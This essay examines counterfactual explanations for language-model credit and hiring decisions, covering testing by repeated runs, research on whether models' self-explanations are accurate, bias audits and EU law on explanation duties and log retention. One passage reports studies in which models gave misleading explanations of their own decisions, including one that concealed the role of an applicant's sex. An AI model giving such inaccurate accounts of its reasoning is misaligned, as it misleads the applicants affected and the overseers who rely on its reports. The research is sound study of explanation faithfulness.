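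The second example matters for contestation because applicants normally don't see the instructions. Suppose the toy lender's instructions describe a recent move as a warning sign, and the model would have approved the applicant without that sentence. She can't change the instructions, but the counterfactual shows her which rule to challenge.

Wording probably matters most in borderline cases. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave the model Llama 3.3 70B the same task in 50 wordings. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary between yes and no, which is where the nearest counterfactuals lie.

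### From "would" to "would probably"

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same file can lead to approval in one run and refusal in the next. A counterfactual for such a model has to compare the probability of approval before and after a change to the file.

Suppose the lender runs the applicant's original file 20 times and the model approves it 6 times. The lender then changes the debt in the file from 12,000 to 9,200 euros, and the model approves 14 of 20 runs. To judge whether the difference could be luck, the lender can divide it by its standard error:

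$$z=\frac{\hat p_2-\hat p_1}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the two approval rates, $\hat p$ is the rate for all runs together, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs. If a change has no effect, $z$ will be above 2 or below −2 in about 5% of tests.

| Change to the file | Original | Altered | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of €9,200 instead of €12,000 | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 2.5 |
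| A politer cover letter | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 1.0 |

The first result is decent evidence that the debt mattered. The second is weak evidence that the letter did, because a gap of three approvals often arises by chance. If the letter raises the approval rate from 30% to 45%, the lender would need about 80 runs of each file to show the effect at this standard.

These tests are less convincing when someone tries many alterations and reports only the strongest result. If an alteration had no effect, a $z$ at least 2.5 from zero would occur about 1% of the time. With ten alterations, a common correction lowers the threshold to 0.5% for each, so the result about the debt would no longer be significant. The applicant could then repeat that one comparison with fresh runs.

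Even if lowering the debt has a real effect, the lender cannot truthfully tell the applicant "with a debt of 9,200 euros, you would have got the loan", because the model still refused the altered file in 6 of 20 runs. The lender could truthfully write that the model approved her actual file in 30% of test runs and would have approved it in about 70% with the lower debt. The 30% approval rate gives her a reason to ask for a review, because if the lender ran the model only once, her refusal was partly due to chance.

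The lender could remove most of this luck by running every application 20 times and following the majority. If the true approval rates are 30% and 70%, at least 11 of 20 runs will end in approval about 2% of the time for the original file and 95% of the time for the altered one. The counterfactual is then almost as reliable as one for a fixed classifier, but it takes 20 times as much computation. A majority vote does not help with files that the model approves about half the time.

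Developers can also reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. This makes the output more consistent, though not always identical. It also hides how close a decision was. If the model always gives its most likely answer, an applicant with a 49% chance of approval gets the same refusal as one with a 1% chance.

Someone with access to the model's internal probabilities may not need repeated runs. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gave models credit profiles, asked whether each applicant was a good or bad risk, and read the probability of each word before the model chose one. If "Bad" has a probability of 0.35 and "Good" 0.15, the model leans towards "Bad", which has 70% of their combined probability. This method is harder to use with a model that writes a long chain of reasoning first, because the final probabilities depend on what it happened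 to write.

### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, have developed a general method for finding the parts of a prompt that lead to a certain kind of output. It works as follows:

1. Run the prompt several times, and have a separate classifier score each output for the property of interest, such as toxicity.
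2. Combine the scores into one number, such as the average or the share of toxic outputs, and stop if it does not exceed a chosen threshold.
3. Hide one piece of the prompt, such as a word or sentence, behind underscores. Run the altered prompt several times and score it in the same way. Repeat this for every piece.
4. Record each piece that brings the number below the threshold when hidden.
5. Try combinations of the remaining pieces, starting with the smallest, until there are enough explanations or time runs out.

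An explanation is minimal, meaning no part of it would be enough alone. The user must choose the threshold and how to combine scores, and different choices produce different explanations.

Goethals and her co-authors tested the method on two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In one experiment, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labeled each story's political leaning. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, both models produced right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. Hiding "RFK" reduced the count to 3 for LLaMA, and hiding "Trump" reduced it to 0 for OLMo. Hiding the word "to" also reduced it to 1 for OLMo, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance but has no clear explanation.

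Ten runs are few for judging whether an edit matters. If a headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time, an edit with no effect still has a 17% chance of scoring below the threshold of 5 in 10. Testing each word of a ten-word headline would then produce one or two explanations by chance.

The words that appeared most often in explanations had some predictive value. Among headlines the researchers had not yet analysed, the 100 with the most of these words led to right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate from 49.8% to 31.4%.

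The other two experiments were less convincing. New prompts built from words in the explanations for toxic output led to toxic text 3.0% of the time, against 2.3% for prompts built from any words in the prompts that had produced that output. There were 100 prompts of each kind and the results varied widely, so this difference could easily be due to chance. In the story-writing experiment, the researchers hid whole sentences to find which ones caused negative sentiment. Rewording the sentences they found lowered the average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, while rewording random sentences lowered it to 0.31.

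None of these experiments involved decisions about people, which Goethals and colleagues leave to future work. The method would be simpler for such decisions in one respect, because a lender needs no separate classifier to tell approval from refusal. But it could require many runs. If a file has 40 sentences and each version is run 20 times, testing each sentence takes 820 runs, including those for the original, and testing all 780 pairs of sentences takes another 15,600.

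Hiding text also may not tell an applicant everything she wants to know. If the model approves her file once the sentence about debt is hidden, she learns that the debt counted against her, but not how low it would have to be for approval. To find that out, the lender would have to test different amounts. Hiding text cannot show that an additional document would have helped, because it only removes information. A blank space where the debt should be may also count against her, so hiding the debt could make approval less likely even if the debt hurt her application.

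### Asking the model for a counterfactual

A self-explanation is a general-purpose model's account of its own output. A lender could ask the model, "What is the smallest change that would have led you to approve this application?" and copy the answer into its notice. Researchers can check such answers by making the suggested change and giving the altered application to the same model in a new session.

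Mayne, Kearns and their co-authors tested seven models on three tasks: predicting from a few facts whether someone earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible profiles, so they could run the model on all of them and find the true nearest counterfactual.

When the models were asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, their answers were nearly always valid but made far larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 achieved 100% validity on all three tasks, but in 46% of the house-price cases where it had to raise the price above the threshold, it proposed the largest house in the dataset. For the applicant in the toy example, this would be like being told that she would have got the loan with an income of 20,000 euros and no debts.

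When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually suggested one too small to change the decision. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows how often each model found a true nearest counterfactual when asked for one.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 32% | 10% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 7% | 11% |
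| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 11% | 10% |
| o3 | 26% | 24% | 18% |

The reasoning models picked the closest of four profiles in 98% to 100% of trials, so arithmetic does not explain their failures. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no attempt to predict its own answer. The model often reasoned about the decision boundary of an external model instead. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

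In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), seven open models revised texts to obtain a different answer. Two of the six datasets concern people. One contains yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and the other covers whether someone earns over $50,000. The table shows the share of valid counterfactuals for six of the models, first in a new session and then with the earlier conversation visible to the model. The seventh, Gemma 2 9B, rarely produced a counterfactual for these tasks.

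| Model | Decisions, new session | Decisions, same session | Income, new session | Income, same session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 9% | 6% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 73% | 68% | 99% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84% | 90% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 84% | 66% | 34% | 50% |

Only a new session is a fair test of a counterfactual, because the model made its original decision without seeing the conversation that produced the counterfactual. A lender that checked Mistral Small's income counterfactuals in the same conversation would think nearly all of them were valid, when almost half were not. On school mathematics problems, no more than 13% of any model's counterfactuals were valid in a new session when the researchers simply asked for one. Mistral Small's share rose from 0% to over 70%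 when they asked it to name the parts of the problem behind its answer and then change only those, but the other models stayed at 10% or below.

### Have newer models improved?

The largest models in these two studies are now well behind the best available. Newer studies are more encouraging, but they don't compare the models' suggestions with the smallest change that would actually alter the decision.

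Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in model size raised the share of valid counterfactuals, edits that changed the model's answer, by about 12 percentage points. On film reviews, that share averaged 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. When the researchers asked the models to name the decisive words and then change only those, the edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators considered important, but they often changed the answer less reliably. A lender might prefer these explanations because they look more sensible, even when they describe the model less accurately.

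Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer, in this case another model, predict its answer about a similar person. They measured the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

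If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30%, because errors fall from 20% to 14%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a concurrent study that included human observers, also found positive results, according to the same paper.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observer models made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was 6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8% for GPT-5.2. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Someone who read only the explanation would have no reason to suspect that sex mattered. But this was not typical,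 and in the income task, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the similar person differed in sex or race.

A 6% rate of misleading explanations is too high for a lender that sends thousands of notices, especially because nobody can tell which explanations are misleading by reading them. The lender can, however, detect many of them by running the model.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared asking models to explain their decisions with testing them by altering the input and rerunning the model. The task was to decide whether two records describe the same thing or person, which matters for credit because a lender that gets it wrong can attach someone else's debts to an applicant. The study used product, restaurant and invented records with Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models' rankings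 of which details had mattered changed with the style of the prompt, and their counterfactuals often did too. Testing was significantly more reliable but much more expensive. A hybrid method, which uses the model's own explanations to decide which details to test first, was about as good as full testing at as little as a tenth of the cost.

The most sensible role for self-explanations seems to be suggesting changes to test. The toy lender could ask the model for five possible changes, run the file with each change 20 times, and tell the applicant only about the changes that worked. That takes 100 runs, plus 20 for the original file.

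### Does a model have special knowledge of itself?

A lender would have a stronger case for asking a model to explain its decisions if the model had reliable access to their causes, but the evidence for such access is mixed. Mayne, Kang and their co-authors replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which suggests a small advantage from self-knowledge.

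Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other about as well as itself. This does not directly contradict the positive result, because that experiment compared written explanations, while Karvonen and colleagues compared yes-or-no predictions after training. But even the positive result is too small for a lender to rely on.

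Their work also shows how easy testing has become. An investigating model tests 5 to 15 edits of a prompt and compares many answers to each version. In one case, a model misstated the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. A full investigation cost about one to two dollars, less than the 5 to 10 dollars Stewart assumes for handling a credit report dispute. Loan files may be longer and cost more to investigate. The researchers also gave a predicting model three tools that read the target model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of an edit's effect.

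### Changing names in credit and hiring tests

Researchers have used alteration tests on language models mainly to look for discrimination. They give a model the same application under different names, or change the applicant's stated race or sex, and compare the results.

Findings vary on which groups models favour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models released over three years, using 24,024 pairs of résumés per model to test for racial bias. Only one model favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured black-sounding names tended to favour female names. The review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found disadvantages for women and minorities. In one of them, advice was least favourable for names associated with black women.

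The same review describes a test by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage, with the analysis fixed in advance. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, one or two of 36 would appear significant by chance. They also found that whether a model rated applicants one at a time or ranked them against each other could matter about as much as the demographic differences. An auditor therefore has to test the model the way the employer uses it. If the employer has the model rank applicants, a test that has it rate them one at a time may miss bias that affects them or find bias that never does.

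An average over many files can also hide an effect on a few. Suppose a name makes no difference in 900 clear cases but lowers the chance of approval by 20 percentage points in 100 borderline ones. The average gap is only 2 points. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) addresses this problem in a mortgage test by comparing black- and white-sounding names within each band of credit scores. An applicant can avoid it by testing her own file. If the model approves it in 6 of 20 runs under her name and 14 of 20 under another, she has good evidence that the name affects her own case.

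A test that changes only the name may still miss discrimination. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that changing only a protected attribute in a credit file leaves proxies such as the postcode in place, so it instead compares people from different groups who have similar finances. Free text contains even more proxies. The review reports that language models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that ordinary prose in résumés revealed demographic identity even after identifying details were removed. A fair test for an applicant who writes in a dialect would include a version of their text in standard English with the same facts.

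Testers can also look beyond the usual protected characteristics. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) has a model write two versions of a loan application that are as similar as possible, except that one clearly contains some concept and the other does not. The aim is to find influences that models leave out of their explanations, which asking them for their reasons cannot reveal.

### What gets easier

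A general-purpose model can consider evidence that a fixed classifier has no input for. The toy lender's formula ignores the applicant's 20,000 euros in savings, so she has to persuade an employee that this overruling evidence matters. A language model can read her savings statement and a letter explaining why she moved. The lender can then run the file with and without each document. If approvals rise from 6 of 20 to 17 of 20 when the savings statement is included, she knows which document to send when she asks for a review.

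With a language model, she can also describe her suspicion in her own words rather than being limited to the features on a fixed classifier's list. She can ask what would happen if her file did not mention her parental leave, or if her employer's letter were in German instead of Turkish, and the lender can make the edit in seconds.

The same flexibility gives applicants a new way to influence decisions without changing any facts. A well-written letter might raise the approval rate because it is persuasive, which would favour people who write well or can pay for help. The lender can check for this by replacing the letter with a plain list of the facts in it and running the file through the model again.

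## Who owes the explanation when the deployer uses another company's model?

The lender owes the explanation, even if the model belongs to another company. The GDPR puts the duty on the controller, Article 86 of the AI Act puts it on the deployer, and the Consumer Credit Directive puts it on the lender by name. The lender fills all three roles. But the supplier controls much of what the lender needs to explain a decision, including the version of the model that made it.

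Suppose the toy lender replaces its formula with another company's general-purpose model. The lender's software sends each applicant's file and a set of written instructions to that company's servers. The model returns "approve" or "refuse", and no employee looks at the file.

### Controller and processor

The lender is the controller because it chooses to assess the applicant, selects which of her data to send and decides what to do with the answer. The supplier is normally a processor, a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. The GDPR requires a contract between them that obliges the supplier to help the lender respond to applicants' requests as far as possible. The lender may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of meeting the regulation's requirements. The CJEU has rejected complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision,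 and it is unlikely to accept a supplier's refusal to share information, since the lender chose the supplier.

If the supplier uses applicants' files for its own purposes, such as training its next model, it becomes a controller for that use. The applicant could then ask the supplier what it does with her data, but she would learn only about that use, not why she was refused.

### Who is the provider?

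*General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, points out that a model and the system built around it can have different providers under the AI Act. Who provides the credit system depends on what the lender has bought.

| What the lender obtains | Provider of the credit system |
|---|---|
| A finished credit-assessment product that a vendor built on someone else's model | The vendor |
| Access to a model, around which the lender builds its own software | Very probably the lender, which is then both provider and deployer |
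| A ready-made general-purpose assistant, which the lender instructs to decide on loans | The lender or the supplier, depending on the supplier's terms |

The third arrangement is the hardest to classify. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A lender that uses an AI office assistant to decide on loans seems to meet this condition.

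However, the assistant may have been high-risk from the start. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which will not be binding even in their final form, a general-purpose system that its supplier presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses in its terms, manuals and advertising. A clause in the terms is not enough if the supplier's own examples promote those uses. If the assistant was already high-risk, the supplier would be the provider, and the lender would not have changed the system's purpose.

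When a lender becomes the provider in this way, Article 25 obliges the original supplier to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the lender targeted access for testing and validation. That access is close to what the lender would need to test counterfactuals. But the supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

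If the Commission keeps its draft wording, the duty to cooperate will rarely apply to suppliers of general-purpose systems. A supplier owes no cooperation if it consistently excludes high-risk uses, and otherwise it is already the provider. A lender that ignores an exclusion takes on all the provider's duties, and the supplier does not have to help it meet them.

A second route is Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act leaves the details to the two companies, and a small lender has little chance of changing a large supplier's standard terms.

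### What the lender learns, and from when

A lender that buys a finished product is entitled to instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to cover the system's accuracy, any changes the provider has planned in advance, and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs. They must also describe the system's capabilities to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A vendor whose product offers no explanations could argue that this item does not apply, although Article 13 also requires a design that lets deployers interpret the output. A lender that built the system itself would receive no instructions under Article 13, because it would have to write them.

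The supplier of the underlying model has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must publish a summary of its training content and inform companies that build systems on the model about the model's capabilities and limitations, though trade secrets limit what it has to disclose. ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* lists the minimum contents of the documentation for these companies, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies and release date. The documentation helps a lender decide whether to use the model, but it does not explain any individual refusal, and applicants have no right to it.

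The lender could cite Recital 101 of the AI Act, which says companies need this information to fulfil their obligations "under this or other regulations". Those would include the GDPR. But the binding text of Article 53 mentions only obligations under that Act.

As a deployer, the lender has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, ensure that the input data it controls are relevant, monitor the system and keep its logs. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. An employer that uses such a system to reject job applicants must tell them too. Before first using the system, lenders must assess its impact on fundamental rights, including how they will handle complaints, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to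 the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

These duties start on different dates. The table combines the amended list on ai-act-law.eu with the transitional rule for older models in the commentary *Article 111*.

| Article | Who owes what | Applies to a credit or hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The system's provider gives the deployer instructions for use | From 2 December 2027 |
| 25 | The original supplier cooperates with a new provider, and model suppliers sign a written agreement | From 2 December 2027 |
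| 26 | The deployer oversees the system, keeps logs and informs affected persons | From 2 December 2027 |
| 53 | The model's supplier documents the model | Since 2 August 2025, or by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

If the lender starts using its system before December 2027, the grace period for existing systems may delay its duties further. The supplier might end that period by replacing the model. Replacing the model is a bigger change than retraining it, but it is unclear whether it counts as a significant change to the system's design.

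### Could the supplier be a decision maker?

In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated an agency's credit score as an automated decision because lenders drew strongly on it. The toy lender draws even more strongly on the model's answer, since nobody checks it. An applicant might therefore argue that the supplier has decided about her and owes her the explanation. She could add that, as in SCHUFA, the lender may lack information that only the supplier has.

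SCHUFA chose to score people, collected the data, developed the criteria and sold the results to many lenders. The supplier of a general-purpose model does none of this for loan applications. The lender picks the applicants, sends the data and writes the criteria, and the same model might approve a rejected applicant if the lender deleted one sentence from its instructions. The duties to explain a decision and to let people contest it bind controllers, so a court would first have to find that the supplier determines why and how the lender's applicants are assessed, and selling a general-purpose model is weak evidence of that.

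The toy lender is also better informed than a bank that buys SCHUFA's scores, because it can send altered files to the model whenever it likes, while the bank cannot put altered data through SCHUFA's formula. The supplier knows how it trained the model but has no reason to know why the lender treats a recent move as a warning sign.

The analogy works much better for a vendor that builds a credit product on someone else's model. If the vendor chooses the criteria, adds its own data and sells recommendations that lenders nearly always follow, it does much the same as SCHUFA. The model's supplier would come close to this position if it offered a ready-made credit check with its own criteria. Even then, the lender would owe the explanation and review that the Consumer Credit Directive requires.

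### When the model is gone

The lender can test a counterfactual by running the same version of the model on altered files, without the training data or the model's weights. It can no longer do this once the supplier updates or withdraws that version.

Suppose the lender uses a supplier's model to refuse an applicant in January 2028, and the supplier withdraws the model that September. When a court hears her case in 2029, nobody outside the supplier can run that model. The lender can run her application through its new model, but this only shows what the new model would decide. The lender may not even know which version it used to refuse her, because suppliers can offer a model name that always points to their newest version.

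Some disputes can be resolved without the version of the model that made the original decision. If the lender recorded an applicant's debt incorrectly, it can correct the figure and decide again with its current model, which gives her what she wants. She needs the old version when she has to prove something about the original decision, such as that her name caused the refusal.

### What would someone have to keep?

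*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes "decision–action lineage", an auditable record that runs from source data through retrieval and model inference to the decision and its effects. The lender would need the following parts of such a record to test a counterfactual later.

| Record | Does EU law require anyone to keep it? |
|---|---|
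| The applicant's file as the model received it | The lender must keep the information it used for a consumer credit assessment, but not necessarily in this form |
| The lender's instructions | Not expressly, though the lender needs them to explain the procedure it applied |
| Documents that the system retrieved, as they were that day | Not expressly, unless they formed part of the information used for the assessment |
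| The exact model version and settings, such as the temperature | Only if the system's logs contain them |
| Every output, including repeated runs | Only if the system's logs contain them |
| A working copy of the model | No, only a contract can secure this |

The fourth and fifth rows depend on the AI Act's rules on logs. From December 2027, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with their other records under financial services law, which may require a longer period. In the example, a lender not covered by financial services law could delete its logs in July 2028, two months before the supplier withdraws the model.

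The Act also gives little detail about what the logs must contain. For remote biometric identification, it expressly requires a record of the input data that led to a match. For credit and employment, it sets only the general aim of making risks, major modifications and the system's operation traceable. A log with the time, the model version and the answer might satisfy this, but nobody could use it to test a counterfactual.

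The six-month rule covers only records "under their control", which leaves another gap. The lender controls the record of what its software sent and received, but records on the supplier's servers, such as which version handled the request, are under the supplier's control. A company that supplies only the model is neither provider nor deployer of the high-risk system, so the rule does not bind it, and the lender has to secure those records by contract.

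The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market or into service. That is long enough for most disputes, but the documentation is meant for the authorities, and a description of a model can't be used to test what output the model would give for an altered file.

Companies may not keep records for even the six months. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems.

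Under Article 18 of the GDPR, the applicant can require the lender to keep her personal data if she needs them for a legal claim, even if the lender no longer needs them. This covers her file and the model's output about her, but not the model itself.

### Cost, security and data minimisation

A supplier that objects to the expense of keeping every old version available could load a retired version a few times a year and run all the pending tests together, since disputes rarely need an answer the same day. Most of the expense comes from keeping specialised hardware ready to run a model that hardly anyone uses. Storage costs far less. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs tens of dollars a month to store.

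Their security objection is stronger. An old version may have weaknesses that the supplier has since fixed, and each extra copy is one more that someone could steal. The supplier can reduce this risk by running the tests itself on an isolated machine and returning only the results. The applicant then has to trust the supplier to use the right version, though an independent auditor could check this.

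Lenders will point to data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations may process only the personal data they need. Loan files contain payslips, bank statements and details about partners and employers, and most refused applicants never complain. Keeping every complete file for years would put many people at risk of a data breach for the benefit of a few. Still, the GDPR permits a controller to keep data it needs for legal claims. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the complete record of every refusal for a fixed period, such as a year, and longer only if the applicant contests the decision.

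The lender can also run tests before the supplier withdraws the old version. If the contract requires three months' notice, the lender can tell everyone with an open dispute and test any changes to their applications that they ask about. It could also test a standard set of changes at each refusal and store the results, although applicants could not choose the changes themselves.

A lender that cannot get such terms could run an openly available model on its own servers. It would control the version, the settings and all the logs, and no supplier could withdraw the saved copy. But it would have to pay for the hardware and security, and it might receive less documentation, because Article 53 exempts most suppliers of open-source models from the duty to provide it.
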